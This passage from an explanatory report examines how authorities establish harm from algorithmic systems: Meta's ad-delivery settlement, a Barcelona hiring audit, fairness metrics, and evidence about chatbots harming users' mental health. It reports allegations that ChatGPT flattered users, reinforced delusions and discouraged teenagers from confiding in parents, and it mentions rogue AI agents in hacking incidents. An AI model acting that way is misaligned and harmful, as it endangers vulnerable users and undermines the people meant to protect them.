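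The developers' published results already contradicted the advertisement, so the FTC didn't need to test the product or gather its users' texts. This kind of check takes little work, but it doesn't measure how well the detector worked for Workado's customers. Those customers might have submitted text from newer AI models, for instance, whereas the students had used only ChatGPT.

According to the FTC, the final order prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The company must also email eligible customers about the settlement. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) adds that when Workado makes such a claim on a web page, it must describe its evidence on that page no later than a day after making the claim.

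### Meta's housing advertisements

Discrimination can also occur when a system makes no identifiable mistake about any one person. Someone who never sees an advertisement for a flat doesn't know what they missed, and nobody can say that they in particular should have seen it. An authority can find this discrimination only by comparing groups.

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over its delivery of housing advertisements. It alleged that Meta's algorithms used data related to sex and race to predict which advertisements would interest each user, which skewed who saw them. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within a week. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* gives the civil penalty as $115,054, the legal maximum. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to build a system that would make the audience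 for a housing advertisement resemble the people eligible to see it.

The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's chosen criteria and has recently seen an advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms. The calculation gives more weight to people who saw more advertisements in the previous 30 days, since they had more chances to see this one too. The actual audience is the people to whom Meta showed the advertisement, weighted by impressions, the number of times it appeared to them. The difference between the two is:

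gap = ½ × Σ |e − d|

For each group, e is its share of the eligible audience's impressions and d is its share of the advertisement's impressions. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women, the gap is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the impressions from women to men to close it. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression counts twice, once as an excess in one group and once as a shortage in another. (The settlement calls this measure "variance", although it isn't the statistical measure of that name.)

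While an advertisement is running, Meta's Variance Reduction System estimates the gap between the audience that sees it and the audience eligible to see it. Meta normally chooses what to show a user through an automated auction that weighs each advertisement's bid and the chance that the user will respond. The new system raises or lowers the bids to narrow that gap.

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced numerical targets and an independent reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. The targets apply to the share of advertisements whose gap stays below a limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports these results for May to August 2024, for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

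| Size of the gap | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| By sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| By estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| By estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse also created artificial data to test Meta's method, and checked whether small samples and missing information could have changed the outcome. But it calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, so it would have had little chance of noticing if Meta had miscounted the people who saw an advertisement.

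Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each with a $20 budget for 24 hours, and labelled one in each pair as housing, which switched the system on. They used advertisements for other things, such as hair products and university courses, because Meta requires real housing advertisements to have the label. They estimated that in all 18 relevant pairs, the gap by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

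That estimate partly favours Meta. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the advertisements with the system on, and those advertisements would tend to be close to their own average. The effect is still visible without this estimate. When the researchers labelled a hair-product advertisement as housing, 43–44% of the people who saw it were Black, compared with 60–65% without the label.

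Advertisements run with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw it less. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the audience becomes more equal without anyone gaining. It was avoidable, since they reached more people in every group for the same money by dividing the budget equally between groups.

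The targets allow this because they count impressions, so an algorithm that shows an advertisement once to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a gap of zero. The targets also count small and large advertisements equally. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. Meta could in theory meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions unbalanced, although the researchers did not show that it had done so.

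Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that accurate compliance data in reports on automated cars may not support a broader claim about how well a system works. Guidehouse's reports are good evidence that Meta met its targets, if its data were correct, but much weaker evidence that more Black families heard about homes to rent.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where the settlement's targets don't apply. Its effect there seems weaker. When Imana and colleagues gave the hair-product advertisement a job or credit label, 55–60% of its audience was Black, closer to the result with no label.

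Court oversight of the housing system was due to end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest covering the period up to August 2024. Those reports can't show whether Meta kept meeting the targets until the end of the settlement, or whether it has kept the system running since.

### From the tool's results to the final decision

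In hiring, people usually make several decisions after an algorithm produces its results. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited this process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. The agency's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, then choose a shortlist for the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022.

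Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the shortlists show clear differences for some kinds of job:

| Kind of job | Share of women shortlisted | Share of men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
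| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The overall hiring figures may hide these differences partly because women did as well as men in the lowest-paid and part-time jobs. The hiring data may also be incomplete, since the agency doesn't systematically find out what happens after it sends a shortlist to an employer.

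TalentClue did not disclose how it matches or ranks candidates, to either the agency or the auditors. The audit therefore can't separate the platform's influence from the analysts'. An invented example shows what an authority could learn if it had the platform's results as well:

| Stage | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Appeared in the tool's results | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
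| Shortlisted by an analyst | 42 | 60 | 0.70 |
| Hired by the employer | 12 | 12 | 1.43 |

In this case, auditing the tool would show no gap between men and women, and neither would comparing applicants with hires. The gap appears only in the middle step, where analysts passed over more women. The employers then hired a larger share of the women they saw, perhaps because the analysts had held women to a higher standard. New York's hiring-tool law requires an audit of the automated tool, so an employer could comply and still miss this problem.

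Results can also change over time. At Barcelona Activa, the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also roughly halved, from 18% to 9%, which alone would have reduced the difference to about 3.3 points. The rest of the decrease might reflect fairer treatment or a change in who applied.

### Which measure of fairness?

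The ratios in the Barcelona audit come from a 1978 American guideline, often called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate counts as a sign of adverse impact, but not as proof of illegal discrimination. EU and Spanish law have no equivalent threshold.

A ratio can be misleading when almost everyone gets the same result. If a store's software wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent customers in one group and 0.3% in another, it correctly ignores 99.9% and 99.7% of them. The ratio of those last two percentages is 0.998, which easily passes the four-fifths test. But innocent customers in the second group are three times as likely to be flagged.

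Different measures can also conflict, even when the software works equally well for everyone. In the next example, it catches everyone on the watch list and has a false-match rate of 0.1% for both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People on the list | 100 | 20 |
| False alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 50% | 17% |

Innocent people in both groups are equally likely to set off a false alert, but an alert about someone in group B is much more likely to be wrong. The company could raise the share of correct alerts in group B to 50% by reducing that group's false-match rate to 0.02%, but innocent people in group A would then be five times as likely as those in group B to set off a false alert. Because of how the share of correct alerts is calculated, when base rates differ, software that catches some listed people and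 makes some false matches can equalise both this share and the false-match rate only by catching a different proportion of the listed people in each group. Here it could catch only 20 of the 100 listed people in group A, which would lower that group's share of correct alerts to 17%, the same as group B's.

For a system like Rite Aid's, the risk to an innocent customer seems the more important measure, because that person bears the harm. An employee deciding whether to trust an alert also needs to know how often alerts are right. But a company's own choices can create part of the difference in base rates between groups. If it installs most of its cameras in Black neighbourhoods, it will probably put more Black people on its list.

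In a data set as large as Barcelona's, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The same candidate may also appear in many pairings, so the data contain less independent information than if each pairing involved a different person. This matters most for small groups. The audit found that analysts shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates and 11.9% of men, but the first figure is based on only 285 records, which might come from far fewer people. Galdón-Clavell treats that figure as indicative.

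### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Investigators need to know who is in each group to compare them, and companies often don't collect this information. The FTC used the main racial group in a store's area as a substitute for customers' race. It also compared alerts for entries on the watchlist with typically male and female names, but most entries had no name, and any name belonged to the person on the list rather than the customer who set off the alert.

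Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates their race with a statistical method that combines surname with the racial make-up of their area. Its calculations leave out people whose sex or estimated race is unknown. Guidehouse found that Meta would still have met all its targets if every advertisement with a large discrepancy in its counts had failed the limits.

Errors in guessing people's race can hide discrimination. If an advertisement reaches 10% of Black users and 20% of White users, but a quarter of the people in each estimated group belong to the other, the measured rates will be 12.5% and 17.5%, which is half the real difference. The errors may not be random, however. A method that guesses race from surname and area is likely to work best for people in segregated neighbourhoods, who may see different advertisements from everyone else.

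In the Barcelona data, 24% of records lacked information on gender. An auditor can calculate how different the people in those records would have to be from the rest to overturn a result. For jobs paying €15,000–24,000, if gender was missing equally often for women and men, and the men with missing gender were shortlisted at the same rate as other men, analysts would have had to shortlist about 16% of the women with missing gender to close the gap. That is more than twice the rate for women whose gender was recorded. This seems unlikely, so missing data probably don't explain the whole difference.

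Such calculations cannot help with people who are absent from the data. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but the data contain none. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

### What caused the gap?

A company can reasonably object that a difference in outcomes doesn't show that its system discriminated, since women and men may apply for different jobs or have different experience. Barcelona's records contain nothing about candidates' skills or work history, so the audit couldn't compare equally qualified people.

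Auditors can rule out some explanations by comparing similar cases. The vacancies the agency matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those it matched to men. If this were only because women worked in lower-paid sectors, the difference should disappear within each sector. It persisted in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, so the choice of sector can't explain all of it, though differences in experience still might.

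Adjusting for too much can also hide discrimination. If analysts steer women towards junior jobs, comparing women and men within junior jobs will leave out the effect of the steering. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences between candidates justify treating them differently, and can't do so from the data alone.

Experiments provide better evidence of cause. Imana and colleagues ran the same advertisement with and without Meta's system, so differences in advertisers' choices couldn't explain the results. They had to use separate audiences to stop the two copies from competing, so they repeated each experiment on three audiences. An authority could test a hiring platform by submitting matched profiles that differ only in the candidate's sex.

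The Meta settlement limits the gap itself, so Meta has to reduce it whether it comes from users' behaviour, Meta's predictions or competition between advertisers. This makes compliance easier to check and gives Meta a reason to find a remedy without first agreeing on who was at fault. The approach is harder to justify in hiring, where an employer may have good reasons to choose candidates with particular qualifications.

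Barcelona Activa could hide candidates' names and sex from its analysts for a random half of vacancies. If women did better in that half, the analysts' knowledge of who was a woman would be part of the reason women did worse in the other half. If nothing changed, investigators would look next at the search terms and filters, which on TalentClue can include sex and age. The agency kept no record of which terms and filters its analysts had used.

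## How can an authority establish that a chatbot harms its users?

A chatbot's logs record the conversation, but usually not what happened to the user afterwards, such as whether they were in hospital a week later. By contrast, the records of Barcelona's employment agency showed whether each candidate reached a shortlist.

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder tells a chatbot that he feels wonderful and has stopped taking his medication. The chatbot congratulates him, and a month later he is in hospital with mania. An authority would want to know how often such exchanges occur, whether the reply was a bad one, and whether it contributed to his relapse. These are separate questions, and they need different evidence:

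| Question | Evidence needed | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a dangerous exchange occur? | A count of such conversations, the total amount of use, and the error rate of the count | Whether the replies were good |
| Did the chatbot respond badly? | Whole conversations, a clinical standard, and independent raters | Whether the reply changed anything |
| Did the response cause harm? | What happened to the user, and what would have happened with a different reply | How common such harm is |

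### How often dangerous conversations occur

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. The company estimated the share of its weekly users whose conversations contained certain warning signs. The Australian Psychological Society converted two of the shares into numbers of people, using a total of 800 million weekly users. The same calculation works for the third:

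| Sign | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

These are counts of what OpenAI's software flagged, and OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. As with facial recognition, the count depends on how many of the real cases the software catches and how many other users it wrongly flags. If the software catches half of the real cases and makes no false alarms, a flagged share of 0.15% would mean the true number is 2.4 million people a week. If it catches 80% of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, the same share would mean about 500,000.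 OpenAI's post gives neither rate, so an authority would have to ask for both, or have clinicians read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The annual total could range from 1.2 million, if the same users had these conversations every week, to about 62 million, if different users had them each week. Whether the same users return matters because a person who is in crisis for months may need a different response from one who has a single bad night.

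The estimates are now more than a year old. OpenAI said that its definitions and methods would keep changing and that later measurements might not be comparable, so a newer figure could be higher or lower only because the detector changed.

None of these numbers shows that ChatGPT harmed anyone. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour. The count would be the same whether ChatGPT had talked all 1.2 million people out of suicide or made all of them worse. Even an increase would be ambiguous, since people might confide in a chatbot more often if it had helped them before.

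### Whether the chatbot responded badly

OpenAI published the figures alongside an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, that was meant to improve its replies to people in distress. It measured the improvement in three ways:

| Kind of conversation | Undesired responses in real use | Share of responses meeting OpenAI's standard in its automated test | Undesired responses as rated by clinicians |
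|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | Down 65% | 27% before, 92% after | Down 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Down 65% | 77% before, 91% after | Down 52% |
| Emotional reliance | Down about 80% | 50% before, 97% after | Down 42% |

The clinicians' ratings showed smaller improvements than the automated tests. For emotional reliance, for example, failures fell by 94% in the automated test, from 50% to 3%, and by 42% in the clinicians' ratings. Part of the gap may be because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an earlier GPT-5. But a program that grades answers against OpenAI's own written standard could also miss faults that a psychiatrist would see.

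The clinicians didn't always agree with each other either. Two of them reached the same verdict on a response 71–77% of the time. If half of the responses were bad, two raters who guessed at random would agree 50% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

which gives 0.48 for an agreement of 74%, about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. If 80% of the responses were good and the raters guessed "good" that often, they would agree by chance 68% of the time, and κ would be only 0.19. An authority that built a case on one expert's reading of one reply would therefore be on weak ground. It would do better to have several clinicians rate each conversation and to concentrate on the replies that nearly all of them reject.

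The percentages for real use also lack a baseline. A 65% reduction might mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The automated tests can't provide a baseline because OpenAI deliberately filled them with difficult cases. If 9% of the answers in the suicide test fell short, that doesn't mean 9% of suicidal users got a bad answer.

Outside testers can check a chatbot's replies by posing as users, as in the Dutch election test. Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, assessed several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, in its *AI Risk Assessment* (November 2025). The group noted improvements in how they handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. But it rated the overall risk of teenagers using them for mental-health support as "unacceptable", because they couldn't safely handle the full range of conditions. Two of the companies replied that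 the tests ignored features that protect users (Education Week, 2025).

If a product alerts parents when a teenager's messages suggest danger, a tester who reads only the chatbot's replies will miss that safeguard, so the alerts need testing too. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has parental controls and stricter protections. Researchers then found that it failed to tell parents about unsafe conversations promptly, according to Klein (2026), in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*.

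### A harm that is visible in the output

European regulators have also opened investigations into Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI business, over antisemitic content and sexualised material, including deepfake nudes, according to Condon's (2026) *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. These investigators have an easier task in one respect, because they don't need a victim's medical history when the image itself is the wrong. If a chatbot makes a sexual image of a real woman without her consent, an authority needs to establish that the system made it, that the woman is real, and that she didn't agree.

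The authority can also reproduce the failure. Its staff could upload photographs of themselves, ask for nude versions, and count how often the system complies, before and after the company says it has fixed the problem. Images of children are an exception, because making a test image may itself be a crime. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that make nude images of real people without their consent, so if the system often complies with the staff's requests, that could be strong evidence of a breach in the EU.

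When a chatbot writes "I'm always here for you," the message is harmless to most people, but it may harm someone who has stopped seeing friends and is talking to the chatbot for the three-hundredth evening. An authority can't tell these cases apart from the message alone. A tester with a new account won't find the problem, and a tester who plays a lonely user for months can show what the chatbot writes but not how it affects someone who really is lonely. The authority therefore needs evidence from studies that follow actual users over time.

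### What American authorities have asked for

In September 2025, the FTC began a Section 6(b) study of companion chatbots that covers Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The agency asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they use personal information from conversations, and what they tell users and parents about risks. It also asked how they measure, test and monitor negative effects before and after release, especially on children.

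The last question is the most useful for establishing cause, but companies can only report what they have already measured. A company that never followed up with its users would have no data to hand over, though that would also be informative. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the study.

In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of its users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that the coalition asked for information on a wide range of topics. OpenAI said it would respond constructively and that it already directs people in difficulty to real-world help. Condon reported that the Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general for details and got no reply.

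The coalition has announced no result, but on 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. It is not publicly known how far these lawsuits rely on answers to the June subpoena. Florida had already sued in June. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Kentucky brought the first state case against a chatbot company, Character Technologies, earlier in the year.

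The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

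OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or getting things done, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. The average is a weak defence against this allegation because the states are mainly worried about the small share of teenagers who may use ChatGPT for hours a day. If 99% of teenagers used it for 10 minutes a day and 1% used it for five hours, the average would still be only about 13 minutes.

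A separate FTC investigation became public on 30 September 2026. The agency had opened it that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Its focus differs from that of the 2025 study, although press reports sometimes describe it as an inquiry into consumer harm. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) calls it the first official American regulatory action on rogue AI agents, after the summer's hacking incidents.

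On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The demands cover security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, which might show what the companies promised chatbot users. The FTC also plans to make executives testify. It has not announced any findings.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

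On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. It was the first AI chatbot in that tier, which covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to AFP's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

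OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, including effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being. Article 34 of the DSA requires an assessment at least once a year and before the company launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already require OpenAI to manage risks, but the DSA focuses on the service and its users.

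Under Article 37, OpenAI also has to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors could check whether the company's count of suicidal users is sound and whether its safeguards work as described. But they might confirm only that OpenAI followed a reasonable process. Guidehouse faced a similar limit when it checked Meta's housing advertisements, because it worked from totals that Meta supplied.

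Article 40 is probably the most valuable part of the law for establishing cause. It lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. They could ask for the results of OpenAI's own experiments, or for usage records from people who had agreed to take part in a health study. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

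It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. The Commission classified it as a search engine to bring it under the law. OpenAI could argue that a user who talks to it every night about a divorce isn't searching for anything. The Commission would presumably answer that it designated the whole service and that its list of risks mentions mental well-being. If they disagree, a court may have to decide before researchers get the conversations most relevant to harm.

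### What individual cases can prove

Most public evidence of harm consists of individual tragedies. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes several, including the case of a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. According to the Florida Attorney General, the state's prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

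A chat log is sometimes nearly enough to prove that a chatbot caused harm. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug and the user takes exactly that dose an hour later, the authority has little need for statistics. A log is much weaker evidence when the alleged harm is a gradual decline in the user's mood, because illness, debt or the end of a relationship could also explain it.

Coincidence alone will produce many cases in which someone confides in a chatbot and later dies by suicide. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, which is close to the world average. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, there would be 80,000 suicides a year, or about 1,500 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of those people would have mentioned their despair to it. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, 800 more people would die each year, and nobody could tell from the logs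 which deaths it had caused.

Hindsight can also bias a review, because a reviewer who knows that a user died will find ominous sentences in the log. Investigators can reduce this bias by mixing the logs of people who came to harm with logs from similar people who didn't, and asking clinicians who don't know which are which to rate the chatbot's replies in all of them. If the replies were no worse in the first group, they are a less likely explanation for the harm.

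Reviewers also need complete logs, because each side could support its case with accurate quotes from the same conversation. In reply to allegations against it in June, OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged the people concerned to seek real-world support. A conversation that lasted months could contain twenty such suggestions and one answer that did serious damage.

### Following similar people over time

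Researchers can follow a large group of people and compare how heavy chatbot users and the others fare. The comparison is hard to interpret because heavy users differ from the others to begin with.

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on mental health. Lonely people have a 5% chance of a mental-health crisis in a given year, and other people have a 1% chance. If 60% of heavy users are lonely but only 10% of light users are, 3.4% of heavy users will have a crisis, compared with 1.4% of light users, so heavy use will appear to more than double the risk.

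Matching corrects for loneliness if the researchers know who is lonely. They compare lonely heavy users with lonely light users, and the difference in crisis rates disappears. But if their questionnaire identifies only half of the lonely people, the rest end up in the "not lonely" group. In that group, 2.7% of heavy users and 1.2% of light users will have a crisis, so heavy use still appears to more than double the risk.

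Someone who is sliding into depression may also start to use a chatbot more in the weeks before a crisis, which can make the chatbot look like the cause. To tell which came first, researchers have to measure people's mental health before heavy use begins and keep measuring it for months. Short studies are poorly suited to detecting harm that develops slowly, yet much of the available research is short-term, according to Legis1, a news service that summarised a 2026 Congressional Research Service report on companion chatbots.

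### Randomised trials

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not, as in the Oxford medical study, keeps differences between those who choose to use one and those who don't from skewing the results. A November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that some companies say they have run or are running such trials of chatbots built for mental health. It adds that experts want more high-quality studies.

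A trial can't easily measure the worst outcomes because they are rare. At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. They would need only about 1,600 in each group to detect a small change (a tenth of a standard deviation) in the average score on a loneliness questionnaire. Trials therefore tend to measure outcomes like loneliness, and someone has to argue separately that loneliness leads to the more serious harm.

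Ethics also limits what researchers can assign. They can't give a person with a history of psychosis a chatbot that they expect to encourage delusions, but they can give some users a version with stronger safeguards, or ask a random half of heavy users to use it less. Even then, an ethics committee will often insist on excluding people at high risk, who are the people the authority is most worried about. A trial in healthy volunteers could correctly find no average effect while the product harmed one user in 5,000.

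Teenagers are particularly hard to study. Researchers usually need a parent's consent to study a minor, so a teenager who hides chatbot use from their parents is unlikely to be included.

### Changes that companies already make in stages

Companies often give a new feature to a random share of users first, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. An authority could obtain the data from such tests without exposing anyone to a new risk.

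Large chatbot companies have enough users to detect small effects in randomized experiments. Suppose a company with 800 million weekly users gives a new safeguard to a random 1% of them and compares them with another random 1%. Each group contains 8 million people, of whom about 12,000 would normally have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. By chance alone, that number would usually differ between the groups by no more than about 300. If the safeguard reduced it by 5%, or 600 people, the company would see the effect within a week.

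The effect would be harder to interpret. Users who keep getting a helpline number may stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot without feeling any better, or may switch to a different chatbot. To find out, the company would have to contact a random sample of both groups some weeks later, and the people in the worst condition might be the least likely to answer.

Death records would avoid that problem. Each group of 8 million would have about 800 suicides a year, so a difference of around 14% between the groups would probably be detectable. But no company could defend withholding a promising safeguard from millions of people for a year. In four weeks, each group would have about 62 suicides, and the safeguard would have to prevent about half of those in the group that had it for the effect to have a good chance of being detected.

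Someone would also have to link millions of chatbot accounts to death registers. Many users never gave their real names, and few expected an official to connect their conversations to their medical records. The company could reduce the intrusion by keeping the conversations and sending only account identifiers and group labels to a trusted statistical office, which would match them to health records and publish only totals. This would still need a legal basis, and users whose accounts couldn't be matched might differ from the rest.

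| Design | What it compares | Main weakness | Ethical or privacy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case review | One person's log with their history | No way to see what would have happened otherwise | Reading intimate conversations, sometimes of people who have died |
| Matched cohorts | Heavy users with similar light users | Differences that nobody measured | Months of data on people's health and use |
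| Randomised trial | People assigned to different versions or amounts of use | Too small for rare outcomes | High-risk people have to be left out |
| Staged feature change | Random groups of real users | Chat data don't show what happened offline | Users don't know they are in an experiment |

### How much proof does an authority need?

An authority can often act without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Under American consumer-protection law, a company can be liable for deception if it misled people about something that mattered to them. If a state showed that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe for teenagers when the company's own tests had found otherwise, the state could win a deception claim without medical evidence. The FTC can also act against an unfair practice that is "likely to cause" substantial injury, so a pattern of dangerous replies may be enough.

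Allegations in the same lawsuit can require very different amounts of proof. The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people into suicide, and made users lose critical thinking skills. Chat logs may show what ChatGPT told a gunman, but not whether he would have acted without it. To establish that it encouraged suicide, an authority would have to examine both its replies and their effect. Logs can't establish a loss of critical thinking, which would require testing many people's reasoning before and after months of use.

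The evidence an authority needs also depends on the remedy. A few clear examples and a clinician's opinion should be enough to justify requiring a chatbot to stop praising people for giving up their medication, because users would lose almost nothing. Banning emotional conversations altogether would need much stronger evidence, because some of the 1.2 million people who write about suicide each week may have nobody else to tell.

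## What does medical-device oversight show about checking AI both before and after sale?

Most of the authorities described so far examine a product only once people are using it. NHTSA, for example, doesn't approve a car's driving software before the car goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both reviews medical AI devices before sale and collects reports of harm afterwards. Its records show what each kind of check finds in the same products.

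The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 devices that use AI, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) reported that 77% of the AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2025 were for radiology.

Some medical software falls outside this system. The Bipartisan Policy Center says that a tool that only transcribes clinical notes would probably not be subject to FDA oversight, although a function that suggested diagnoses or treatments could be. So the hospital note-taking tool in the earlier example might not legally be a medical device, even if it reversed an allergy warning.

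### The evidence before sale

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market by one of two routes. In a 510(k) clearance, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route instead. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found that these routes accounted for all but two of 882 AI devices.

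Neither route always requires a study in patients. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505, none for 218, and no information either way for 180. Evidence that patients did better is much rarer. Only three of 1,357 authorised devices had a study of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026).

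Requiring a trial with deaths as the outcome would be excessive for software that only measures the volume of a heart. However, hospitals that buy a cleared device usually know how well it read a set of stored cases, but not whether it will help their own patients.

A company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device. Since the end of 2022, American law has let companies ask for approval of future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. For example, a company might plan to retrain its lung-scan software on images from new scanners. Under the plan, it could release the new version only if the software still found at least 90% of tumours in a fixed test set.

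These plans let companies correct faults sooner, but each new version only has to pass the kind of test that companies run before release. According to *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026), the telemedicine lobby group ATA Action wants the FDA to use the plans for generative AI devices. They may be harder to write for these devices, because a device maker that licenses a language model from another company may not know what that company will change next year.

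### Reports and recalls after sale

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would likely cause either if they happened again. It usually has 30 days, or five if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too. The FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

Section 522 of the law on medical devices also lets the FDA order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already in use. But according to the Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, the FDA has said that this authority is limited and that the agency lacks the resources to expand this surveillance significantly.

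By August 2024, companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one. This suggests that weak evidence before sale leads to more recalls afterwards, although the two groups also differed in other ways. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device had a 4.9% chance of being recalled in its first year if it had no such study and a 3.7% chance if it had one, but both estimates were very uncertain.

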